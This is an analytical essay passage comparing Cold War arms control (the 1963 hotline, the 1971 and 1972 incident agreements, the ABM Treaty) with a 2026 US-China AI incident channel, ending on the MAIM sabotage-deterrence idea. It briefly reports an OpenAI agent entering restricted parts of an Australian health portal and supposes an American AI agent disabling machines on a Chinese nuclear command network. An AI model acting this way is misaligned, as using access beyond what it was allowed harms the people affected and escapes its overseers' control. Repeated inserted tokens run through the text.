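McGuire also predicts more generally that China will negotiate seriously once it is far behind and frightened. Wu expects the opposite for nuclear weapons. According to Rust, he argues that China will be able to relax its secrecy and take risk reduction seriously only when it trusts its arsenal to survive an attack. The Chinese government argued similarly in 1964 that the strong would talk about abolition only after others had the bomb. Gallagher doubts that catching up is what matters. In her account, China has cooperated when its leaders believed that the other nuclear powers were moving towards Chinese ideas about security, and those hopes have repeatedly been disappointed.

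The test ban is some evidence against McGuire. He grants that China will not accept real limits while it thinks it can catch up, so his plan needs a gap wide enough to convince China that it can't. In the summer of 1963 China was eighteen years behind the United States in nuclear weapons and had lost Soviet help, but it refused to sign the ban and exploded its first bomb fifteen months later.

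## The 1963 hotline and the 2026 channel for AI incidents

On 20 June 1963, about six weeks before the test ban, American and Soviet diplomats in Geneva signed a memorandum on a direct link between their governments, which newspapers soon called the hotline. It limited nobody's weapons, so it could not lock in an advantage as the test ban might. That makes it one of the easier Cold War agreements to copy, and in September 2026 the United States and China announced a similar channel for AI. But Chinese officials and officers have long doubted this kind of agreement too, for different reasons than they distrust limits.

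### Three agreements between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev often waited hours for each other's messages. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, which hinted at a way to end the crisis, took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington in full. The Soviet ambassador gave his cables to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. On 28 October, Khrushchev had his acceptance of the settlement read out on Radio Moscow because a broadcast was faster than a diplomatic cable.

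The hotline used teleprinters rather than a telephone because officials on both sides thought a written message was less open to misunderstanding and gave a leader time to think. A cable ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each government wrote in its own language and the other translated. Operators worked around the clock and tested the line every hour.

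Washington and Moscow first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. Soviet warships were shadowing the American fleet, so Moscow could compare the message with what the aircraft did. The line also carried less truthful messages. In December 1979 Leonid Brezhnev used it to tell Jimmy Carter that the Afghan government had invited the Soviet troops who had just overthrown it.

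The 1971 accidents agreement set out when the United States and the Soviet Union had to contact each other. It covered any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and the weapon's owner had to try to make it harmless. It also covered unidentified objects on missile-warning screens and signs of interference with warning systems or their communications, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Each side also promised advance notice of test launches if the missiles would fly beyond its own territory towards the other. They would use the hotline for urgent messages.

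The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with ships and aircraft that followed each other at close range. In May 1967, for example, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement banned crews from aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in mock attacks, shining searchlights at their bridges or dropping objects near them. Naval officers from the two countries met every year to review complaints, usually without involving politicians.

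The agreement regulated how ships behaved but not where they could go. In February 1988, Soviet warships in the Black Sea deliberately bumped two American ships that were asserting a right to pass through Soviet territorial waters.

Only the hotline followed directly from the Cuban crisis. The United States had proposed such a link in April 1962, six months before the crisis began, but the crisis gave both leaders a reason to want it. The other two agreements came nine and ten years after the crisis, when talks on limiting missiles were under way and the navies wanted to stop the collisions between their ships.

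### China's crisis of 1969

McGuire, who credits the Cuban crisis with the hotline and the test ban, thinks that China is sceptical of arms control partly because its leaders "have no similar experience to draw from". (He also writes that American-Soviet nuclear talks had achieved nothing of substance before the crisis, which overlooks the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. In it both superpowers agreed to keep nuclear explosions and military bases off a continent and to allow inspections there.)

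China had a nuclear crisis in 1969. In March, Chinese and Soviet troops fought over Zhenbao, a small island in the Ussuri river. In August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear sites. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport in September, and they agreed to avoid further clashes. Chinese leaders still feared a surprise attack, and in October most of them left the capital while their armed forces, including the small nuclear force, went on alert.

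Moscow and Beijing already had a direct telephone line. Kosygin tried to use it on 21 March, but the Chinese operator called him a revisionist and refused to connect him. The Chinese foreign ministry then told Moscow to use diplomatic channels if it had something to say.

McGuire could answer that the 1969 crisis was of a different kind. Kennedy and Khrushchev each had reason to fear the other's weapons, but in 1969 the Soviet Union was in much less danger than China, which had tested its first bomb only five years earlier. Chinese leaders may have concluded that weakness was dangerous and that they needed a stronger deterrent more than a better telephone line. That lesson would fit Li Bin's account of how Chinese experts think about security.

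China eventually accepted confidence-building measures with Moscow, but only after the two countries repaired relations in 1989 and settled most of their border in 1991. In the 1990s they agreed on limits and notification rules for forces near the border and set up a hotline between their presidents, and in 2009 they agreed to notify each other of missile launches. This history counts against the idea that China is wary of such measures because it has never been frightened. It also suggests that a scare isn't enough to produce them. McGuire rejects waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban crisis as too dangerous. China's experience is another reason not to wait, since an agreement might still take twenty years after the crisis.

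### "You are safest when you stay away"

The Chinese objection to rules for close encounters has more to do with the presence of American ships and aircraft. The clearest short account is *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, by Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel of the Chinese army now at Tsinghua. It describes two decades of military talks that kept returning to the same disagreement. The Americans wanted technical discussions on how to avoid dangerous encounters, and the Chinese replied that the encounters in Chinese waters should stop. When the Americans cited freedom of navigation and asked Chinese ships to keep a safe distance, the Chinese answered, "You are safest when you stay away."

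This answer rests on an argument about incentives. An American surveillance flight near the Chinese coast risks a collision, and that risk is one of the few deterrents China can use without starting a fight. If both sides follow good safety rules, the risk falls and the flights become easier to continue. American officials have heard Chinese counterparts compare such rules to giving seat belts to a speeding driver. Thomas Schelling also wrote about how a state can gain in a confrontation by leaving some danger in it.

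The United States replies that its ships and aircraft have a legal right to be there and will come anyway, so the rules can only change how many people die. The record mostly supports the claim that they will come anyway. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot. China held the American crew of 24 for eleven days, yet the surveillance flights resumed about five weeks after the accident. A death and a diplomatic crisis did not end the flights, so the ordinary risk of a collision was unlikely to.

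The comparison with 1972 still favours Washington less than Americans tend to assume. Soviet intelligence ships regularly sat off the American coast and followed American carriers, so each navy gained from rules that protected its own spying. Chinese ships have visited waters near Hawaii and Alaska, but far less often than American ships and aircraft operate near China. A rule that treats both navies equally therefore protects many more American missions than Chinese ones.

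China has nevertheless signed such rules. In 1998 it agreed to hold regular maritime safety talks with the United States. In 2014 the two countries adopted detailed but non-binding rules for encounters at sea, and in 2015 they added rules for encounters in the air. Zhou wants measures like these agreements for cyber operations, AI and space, and credits "professionalism" with helping Washington and Moscow avoid nuclear war. He was encouraged that a new working group had discussed "crisis" for the first time, as earlier meetings had covered only "accidents". He also counts the ABM Treaty and START as confidence-building measures, using the term more broadly than Americans usually do.

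### Unanswered calls

The 2001 and 2023 cases differ, though American critics of crisis channels with China often cite them together. In 2001 the two countries had a line between their presidents, set up in 1998, but no military hotline. After the collision, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would not take their calls. The two defence ministries did not agree on a telephone link until 2008.

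That link existed in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University questions the usefulness of the existing hotline because of this episode. She attributes such silences to the Chinese system, in which no official wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

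Freeman's explanation is probably right for the first hours of a crisis. It is less convincing for 2023, because the Chinese defence ministry said publicly that it had refused the call and blamed the United States for creating the wrong atmosphere. China had also suspended several military channels in August 2022 in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives. Better procedures might help an officer who lacks permission to answer, but they would not help when a government refuses a call as a protest.

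### The announcement of September 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to new talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Two months later their governments had announced few details, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Chow quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, who defended the talks as a way to see how Chinese AI is developing. Without them, she said, Washington would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who suspected that the dialogue was a cover for intelligence gathering could cite her remark as evidence.

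The incident channel began as an American proposal. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and suggested that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal. They did so even though the meeting was the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted by Global Times in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

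Xi's state visit to Washington followed from 23 to 25 September. The American text on AI is part of a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese one is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages in full, and they run almost in parallel:

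| Point | American text | Chinese text (in English) |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
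| Channel | Agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agree to establish one "for AI incidents" |

The wording of the two texts is so close that the governments must have drafted it together. Most of the differences are small. For example, "by November" could mean a meeting in October. In both texts, the governments have agreed to set up the channel, so neither claimed in September that it already existed.

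The White House said the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout and mentions no such agreement. In ordinary technical use, superintelligence means a system that far exceeds human abilities at almost everything. An "SI incident" in that sense would be much rarer than an "AI incident", which might include a faulty drone. Trump uses his term for AI in general, so the two sides probably mean the same thing for now. But a future administration could return to the technical meaning and argue that most incidents fall outside the agreement.

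The texts also appear in very different contexts. The Chinese list begins with an agreement to build a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". AI comes seventh, between narcotics and the loan of two pandas to Atlanta's zoo. According to *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (Wang, 2026), the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that such a relationship rules out "unilateral absolute advantages". The list puts the relationship first and practical measures after it, as Nancy Gallagher's account would predict.

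The concern in Washington was that the talks might expand. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Beijing wants rules made at the United Nations, so his warning was aimed at China as well as American supporters of regulation.

The Chinese statement adds that the two militaries will sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, welcomed this emphasis on crisis management and working-level contact. He told the Associated Press that it could make stability less dependent on the two leaders (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). A channel that depends on good relations between Trump and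 Xi is of little use once they fall out.

### A confidence-building measure without a trigger

The dialogue and the channel would not slow either country's AI research or change the balance of power between them, and they include no verification or enforcement. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, concludes that they are confidence-building measures and not arms control. She defines confidence-building measures as voluntary and non-binding.

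A channel that limits nothing cannot freeze China in second place, so it answers the suspicion China formed over the test ban, but it doesn't answer the objection Zhou describes. If American AI agents are probing Chinese military networks, a channel for explaining accidents could make it safer for them to continue, and a Chinese officer might reasonably prefer that the probing stop. Lonergan's definition also makes the Cold War measures sound weaker than they were. The hotline memorandum and the agreements of 1971 and 1972 were formal commitments between governments, and the agreement on accidents named the events that required a call.

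No such list exists for AI. The fact sheet does not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments may find it hard to agree on a definition. Lonergan notes that Beijing sees AI as a danger to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. Chinese officials might therefore want to report, or hear about, a model that spreads political rumours, while American officials would probably not regard that as an incident.

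*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, is more hopeful. The institute doubts that treaties like those of the superpower era can return in a world of three nuclear "peers". But it sees modest progress outside such treaties, and thinks that agreements on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than agreements on either subject alone.

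Whether the November exchange took place depends on what counts as an exchange. On 11 November Bessent said that a dialogue in Shenzhen would share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the governments had still not given a separate date for the dialogue or said who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

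Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, with their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But neither government appears to have reported a separate session of experts.

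As of 5 December 2026, ten weeks after the September announcement, neither government appears to have said publicly that the channel works. Operators sent the first test message over the 1963 hotline ten weeks after the signing.

### An AI system in a nuclear command network

The most detailed public account of what such a channel might be for comes from a Track II dialogue, in which experts talk without speaking for their governments, run by the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua CISS since 2019. In September 2026, two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, published their proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. They consider an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network, the communications leaders use to order the use of nuclear weapons or hold them back. According to AsiaOne, the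 affected government might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked it.

Suppose, for example, that an American AI agent defending a network detects an intrusion, traces it to a Chinese military network and begins to disable the machines it finds there. One of those machines relays messages to missile units. Chinese officers see part of their nuclear communications fail and do not know why. A Chinese defensive system may already be responding, and American officers may mistake that response for the start of an attack. Jiang warns that such exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to step in, and he proposes a dedicated military hotline for such incidents.

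One government then has to call the other. The Americans could explain the incident, but they may not know that it has happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered restricted parts of an Australian government health portal, and Australia's government did not hear of it until September, according to the magazine Information Age. That case involved a private company and a friendly country. In the nuclear case the Chinese would probably notice first, and Freeman's account suggests that no Chinese officer would dare to telephone before the leadership had met.

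It is also unclear who would answer. In China the foreign ministry's arms control department handles AI diplomacy, but the missile units report to the Central Military Commission, which Xi heads. In Washington several agencies share responsibility for AI, and the Treasury secretary negotiated the channel. A link between the two leaders' offices, as in 1963, would at least reach the people who can decide. Even that link might be slow. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Jiang Zemin, then China's president, did not speak to Bill Clinton for about a week.

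Jiang of Fudan suggests that a caller could describe the operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. In the first few minutes, only "still under investigation" is likely to be honest, because it takes time to work out why an AI agent acted as it did. To prove that the operation was accidental or unauthorised, the Americans would have to share the agent's records, which would reveal the weakness it used to get into the network, and perhaps others like it.

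The Chinese would also have to judge whether the caller was telling the truth, since a government that had deliberately attacked would have every reason to call it an accident. Suppose that Chinese officers, before any call, see a 20 per cent chance that the interference is deliberate. If they think Washington would make the same call in either case, their estimate stays at 20 per cent. Now suppose they expect a call after 90 per cent of accidents but only 45 per cent of attacks, because a government caught lying would not be believed again. A call then lowers their estimate to about 11 per cent, while silence raises it to about 58 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a drawback of promising to use a channel, which is that once both sides expect a call, its absence becomes alarming. Officers should read less into the silence if they know that the other side may not yet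 have noticed the fault.

An act meant to reassure can fail as badly as a reassuring message. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation from the 2010s in which the American team, meaning to show restraint, moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines. The Chinese team concluded that the carrier was now in an ideal position to attack and harder to hit. Nothing was at stake in the exercise, and the participants could explain themselves afterwards.

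Johnson's message about the *Liberty* worked better partly because Soviet ships could watch the aircraft. For an AI incident, the nearest equivalent would be to stop the agent at once and let the Chinese see the interference end. This would give them time to restore their communications and a reason to wait, though it would not prove that the interference had been an accident, since an attacker might also stop after doing enough damage.

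The two governments could make such a call easier by agreeing beforehand on what triggers it and letting duty officers say "under investigation" without asking their leaders. The 1971 accidents agreement, which has a clause on interference with warning systems and their communications, would be a reasonable model for the triggers. Sisson and Jiang also want to keep AI systems from attacking nuclear command networks on their own. Neither proposal, as AsiaOne reports them, would require the two militaries to keep out of those networks altogether, which is what "stay away" would mean here. The Chinese objection is stronger here than at sea, because no country claims a right of free passage through another's nuclear command system.

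## The 1972 missile defence treaty and Russia's demand to count all strategic weapons together

The hotline and the naval rules made it easier for Washington and Moscow to handle accidents, but they did not limit either side's arsenal. On 26 May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev met in Moscow and signed the ABM Treaty on missile defence and the five-year SALT I freeze on missile launchers. For most of the years since, officials in Moscow have argued that limits on offence make little sense without limits on defence, and Russian specialists now extend that argument to AI.

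### The trade

In *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition* (*Foreign Affairs Review*, 2021), Wu describes the 1972 bargain as American restraint in defence in exchange for Soviet restraint in offence. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States and was adding about 200 a year, while Washington had no plans to add any. Soviet leaders feared that American engineers would build a defence good enough to cancel out those missiles. Moscow therefore accepted a limit on its build-up, and Washington gave up a nationwide defence that Congress was not going to pay for anyway. The exchange seems to have favoured the Americans, although Soviet leaders could not be sure that Congress would never fund the defence.

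Both governments had resisted limits on missile defence a few years earlier. Robert McNamara thought missile defence was futile, because the Soviet Union could counter it by adding offensive missiles for much less money. The US Army still wanted it, and many members of Congress could not see why a president would refuse to protect American cities. In June 1967 Lyndon Johnson proposed talks on limiting defences. Alexei Kosygin turned him down, arguing that defences save lives and that offensive weapons were the real problem.

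Three months later McNamara announced a small system to protect American cities from the long-range missiles he expected China to build. American officers saw it as the first step towards a bigger system aimed at the Soviet Union. Then the public turned against the plan, partly because the army intended to place nuclear-armed interceptors near large cities, and Nixon changed the system to protect missile silos instead.

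Nixon's staff drew up four negotiating plans. One suited the Pentagon because it capped Soviet missiles and let each side build twelve defence sites. Henry Kissinger preferred a plan with the same cap but only one site each. The other two were more ambitious and would have added either deep cuts in missiles or a ban on MIRVs, the separately aimed warheads that let one missile attack several targets. According to Wu, Kissinger advised Nixon to offer one of the ambitious plans first, with a demand for on-site inspections that he knew Moscow would reject. Moscow rejected the offer, and the two governments settled on something close to Kissinger's choice, with no limit on MIRVs.

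The treaty at first allowed each side two defence sites, with 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 amendment reduced this to one site. The United States opened its site in North Dakota in October 1975 and closed it four months later because it provided so little protection. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow.

### Senator Jackson and equal numbers

SALT I allowed the United States 1,710 launchers for land-based and submarine missiles and the Soviet Union 2,347, or 37 per cent more. The limits were unequal because the agreement froze each side's launchers at the number it had built or was building. It did not limit long-range bombers, of which the United States had about three times as many as the Soviet Union, or warheads, of which it had roughly twice as many because of MIRVs.

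Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State, was furious about the SALT I ceilings on missile launchers. The American lead in warheads would shrink once Soviet missiles carried MIRVs too, while the Soviet lead in launchers would remain. If every launcher on both sides eventually carried three warheads, the ceilings would allow 5,130 American warheads and 7,041 Soviet ones. Jackson voted for the agreement but attached an amendment calling for equal limits in any later treaty. Nixon also won his support by promising to purge the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the small government body that specialised in these negotiations. By early 1974 only four of its seventeen senior officials were left.

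The amendment had a lasting effect. In November 1974 Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on 2,400 missiles and bombers for each side, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs, and the later treaties also set equal ceilings. Paul Nitze, who had left the American negotiating team in protest, was still not satisfied. He pointed out that Soviet missiles were bigger, so with equal numbers the Soviet force could still carry about twice as much weight.

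Jackson's complaint about SALT I resembles the Chinese complaint about a freeze on AI. But his remedy, an equal ceiling, would now favour China if it could get the chips. Jackson insisted on equality when the United States was behind, and American senators may be less interested in it now that their country is ahead. Nitze's objection would also apply, since Chinese chips are slower and an equal number of them would not provide equal computing power.

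### How a shield can make an attack more tempting

Suppose one country has 1,000 nuclear warheads and another has 100. A third country can destroy nine-tenths of either force in a surprise attack and has 40 interceptors. For simplicity, assume each interceptor always stops one warhead.

| | Large arsenal | Small arsenal |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads before the attack | 1,000 | 100 |
| Warheads that survive the first strike | 100 | 10 |
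| Warheads that the 40 interceptors stop | 40 | 10 |
| Warheads that arrive in retaliation | 60 | 0 |

The large country can still devastate its attacker, but the interceptors would stop all ten warheads that the small country could once have delivered.

Real interceptors sometimes miss. If each has an even chance of hitting, and the attacker aims four at each of the ten surviving warheads, then each warhead has a one in sixteen chance of getting through. The chance that at least one gets through is about 48 per cent. That risk might still deter a cautious leader, but it is much less than the certainty of ten explosions.

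If the small country attacked first, it could fire all 100 warheads, and about 80 would get past the same 40 unreliable interceptors. The shield therefore works best for a country that has already attacked, so the other side may regard it as part of an offensive force. The shield also gives the small country a reason to fire early in a crisis, before it loses most of its weapons. If the small country chose to build more warheads instead, it would need 500, or 400 more than it has, to be sure that ten would get past 40 perfect interceptors after a first strike on its arsenal.

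By the same reasoning, a defence that covers only missile silos can be stabilising because it helps retaliatory weapons survive, so the treaty could allow a few interceptors around silos while banning a national shield.

Something similar happened in the 1960s. The Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, and American intelligence could not tell whether a Soviet air-defence system near Leningrad, known as Tallinn, could also stop missiles. As Wu recounts, the United States responded by developing decoys and MIRVs and aiming more than 100 extra warheads at the two systems. In a war, Moscow would have suffered more with its defences than without them. American analysts later established that Tallinn was useless against missiles, but by then the US military did not want to give up MIRVs.

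Wu applies this reasoning to China. American governments long said that they had sized their homeland defences for North Korea and Iran, and that China and Russia had far too many missiles to need to worry about them. Wu answers that even a small shield might stop the few Chinese warheads that survived an American attack. His argument was stronger in 2021 than it is now. If China had 500 warheads and an attack destroyed nine-tenths of them, 50 would survive, more than the 44 long-range interceptors the United States had in 2025. But in January of that year Donald Trump ordered a much larger shield, later named Golden Dome, to stop missiles from major powers as well, so the old reassurance no longer holds.

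### The withdrawal of 2002

George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it did so in June 2002. He argued that the treaty belonged to a rivalry that was over, and that it kept his government from protecting Americans against terrorists and hostile smaller states.

Russian writers treat the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty as proof that an agreement on one weapon should depend on an agreement on another, which is known as linkage. The Russian parliament had already made START II conditional on the ABM Treaty, and the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. When talks on New START began in 2009, Russia again asked for limits on missile defence. Barack Obama's negotiators refused, and the two sides settled for mentioning the link between offensive and defensive weapons in the preamble.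 Russia added a separate statement that it might leave the treaty if American defences grew enough to threaten it.

Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the Primakov Institute in Moscow, gives the standard Russian account of what happened next in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* (2025). He writes that unlimited American work on missile defence prompted Russia to develop new kinds of nuclear delivery vehicle, which the United States then cited to justify new nuclear weapons of its own. The order of events supports him, since Vladimir Putin presented the new Russian weapons in 2018 as an answer to American defences. But those defences could have stopped only a tiny part of the Russian arsenal, so Russia was guarding against stronger defences that the United States might build later.

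The other Russian conclusion, that Washington abandons treaties when it is ahead, fits the 2002 withdrawal well. Russia was poor and its forces were shrinking, and Bush correctly expected it to do little more than complain. The conclusion fits later cases less well. When Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019, the United States had no missiles of the banned type and accused Russia of having deployed some, so it was behind in those weapons. Russia itself suspended New START in 2023.

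China was not a party to the ABM Treaty, but it may have gained more from it than either signatory. For thirty years the treaty stopped the United States from building the kind of missile shield against China that McNamara had announced in 1967. When Bush withdrew from the treaty, China had only about twenty missiles that could reach the American mainland, and it could not object as a party. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that it is dangerous to rely on an agreement between other countries.

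A joint statement by Xi Jinping and Putin in June 2016 used "strategic stability" in the wider, more political sense that Chinese analysts give it. In June 1990 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev had defined the term narrowly, as a relationship that removes the incentives for a nuclear first strike. They also called for a suitable balance between offence and defence, so the United States once endorsed linking the two. As Karasev (2020) explains in *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability*, the 2016 statement departed from the 1990 definition. Xi and Putin referred to "global strategic stability", which includes respect for other states' interests and restraint in forming alliances, and they objected to American missile defences in Europe and Northeast Asia.

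The wider meaning is hard to use in negotiations, because almost any unfriendly policy can count as destabilising and an inspector cannot verify respect. But it covers threats that the 1990 definition leaves out, such as sanctions, hostile alliances and technology blockades, which a country may face even when it is safe from a first strike. Not every writer in *Foreign Affairs Review* adopts the wider meaning. Wu, who wants Beijing to prepare its own arms control proposals, mostly uses the narrow one.

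Americans disagree about whether withdrawing from the treaty removed a safeguard or a restraint. John Bolton, who handled the withdrawal at the State Department, saw it as a liberation. In the same spirit, Donald Brennan had long before popularised the acronym MAD, for "mutual assured destruction", as an insult, because he thought it perverse for a government to keep its own people exposed on purpose. Joe Biden, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, opposed the withdrawal.

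At first, events supported Bolton's view. Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty three weeks before the withdrawal took effect, and both sides' deployed forces kept shrinking for years. The clearest loss was START II, which would have eliminated all land-based missiles with MIRVs, including the heaviest Russian ones. It was already in trouble, but the withdrawal ended any chance of reviving it. China's large build-up began well over a decade later, and missile defence is probably one of several reasons for it.

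### AI in the Russian view of the strategic balance

Russian specialists see AI mainly as one more technology that could upset the nuclear balance. Karasev starts from the 1990 definition and finds that AI could either reduce or increase the incentive to strike first. Better analysis of radar and satellite data might keep Russia from launching its missiles on a false alarm, a serious danger for a country that plans to fire before enemy warheads land. But underwater drones that used AI to find missile submarines would make previously safe weapons vulnerable and give both sides more reason to strike first.

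He adds two dangers that have no close parallel in 1972. An enemy can feed an AI system false data, either during its training or later, so that it misleads the officers who rely on it. States outside any agreement, or even criminals, can also acquire the tools for a serious cyberattack and so affect the balance between Washington and Moscow. He wrote in 2020, when AI systems performed narrow tasks such as recognising images, and the general-purpose models of 2026 make the second danger more pressing.

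The missile defence example helps to explain why Russians want to discuss all these things together. Suppose that AI helps the attacker to find mobile launchers and raises the share of the large arsenal that a first strike destroys from 90 to 95 per cent. The number of surviving warheads falls from 100 to 50. With the 40 perfect interceptors in place, ten warheads arrive instead of 60. This modest improvement in targeting cuts the retaliation by five-sixths without anyone building another missile or interceptor, and a treaty that counted only warheads would not cover it.

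Stefanovich describes Russia's aim as a single regime for all strategic weapons, nuclear and non-nuclear, offensive and defensive, with AI as one of several technologies that affect it. He suspects that the Biden administration wanted to cut nuclear arsenals while keeping Western advantages in everything else, and he expected Trump to go further and seek outright superiority. Chinese writers express the same fear of locking in an advantage, though Russia differs in having a large nuclear arsenal and being behind in the newer technologies. Stefanovich judges Russian weapons less strictly than American ones, and an American could make the same argument with the countries reversed. He considers Russian hypersonic missiles mostly stabilising so far and traces the instability to American missile defences.

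Alexei Arbatov, a former START negotiator, has generally defended the narrower definition of stability. A definition that covers everything gives negotiators nowhere to start, and the agreements he helped negotiate succeeded partly because they dealt with weapons each side could count. He works at the same institute as Karasev and Stefanovich, so the Russian authors most accessible to foreign readers on this subject are a fairly small group.

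The Russian debate about AI is less public than the American one. The PIR Center, a Moscow institute that studies nuclear proliferation, held a seminar on AI and international security at which a student asked whether Russia had anything like the Western argument between AI optimists and pessimists. Yulia Tseshkovskaya replied that it did, but that the discussion was "more closed in nature", according to PIR Center's *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of International Security* (2025). Much of it takes place inside the AI Alliance, an association of large Russian technology companies that has drafted ideas for regulation up to 2030. Companies discussing rules for their own products have little reason to take up missile defence, so the people who write about AI and the strategic balance are probably not those who know most about the models.

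In strategies, reports and speeches from 2014 to February 2023, American officials mostly spoke of AI as a field in which their country must keep its lead. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel warned in 2014 that Russia and China were trying to close the gap in military technology. Under Trump and Biden, officials also described AI as a contest between political systems, and in 2021 a national commission called it "a values competition". In statements from 2017 to February 2023, Russian officials spoke of catching up. Putin said in 2019 that whoever gained a monopoly in AI would rule the world, and he wanted Russia to have "technological sovereignty". He and his ministers talked about military balance and Russia's standing as a great power, but rarely mentioned values.

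Each government described its own AI as necessary and the other's as a threat, and each could quote the other as evidence. These statements are better evidence of how officials justified their programmes than of what the programmes had achieved. Russian ministers had spoken of wars between machines, but Russian forces appear to have made little use of AI in the first year of the full-scale war in Ukraine. More openness might correct some of this exaggeration, but after the invasion few Americans were inclined to believe Russian assurances.

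### What linkage would do to an AI agreement

If the United States offered Russia an agreement on military AI alone, Russian negotiators would probably ask what Washington would do about missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. The question would be fair, because better targeting makes those weapons more effective. But such a trade would be much harder than the one made in 1972. Satellites could count both interceptor sites and missile launchers, and each government could judge how many of one it would give up for the other. It is hard to say how many interceptors a targeting algorithm is worth, especially when its owner can improve it overnight.

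Moscow has often compromised on linkage. The Soviet Union insisted for years that agreements on missiles must wait for limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a space-based shield, and then signed the INF Treaty and START I without them. In 2010 Russia accepted a sentence in the preamble to New START acknowledging the link between offensive and defensive weapons. Stefanovich himself recommends first steps that don't require a comprehensive agreement. Governments could state on their own which uses of a technology they would never accept, and experts could agree on a glossary of terms such as "artificial intelligence". Since 2022, however, Putin has added a demand by tying nuclear agreements to Western support for Ukraine as well.

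Russia's demand matters less for limits on training frontier AI. Russia is far behind in that field, and the United States and China could begin without it, just as Washington and Moscow began without China in 1972. But Russia is hard to leave out of agreements on AI in submarine hunting, early warning or missile defence.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to apply the logic of the 1972 ABM Treaty to AI. Three Americans wrote it: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the AI data company Scale AI. They expect that if a state saw a rival about to build superintelligence and gain unchallengeable power, it would sabotage the project. If every government knows this, none has much reason to rush.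 They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and cite the ABM Treaty as a model.

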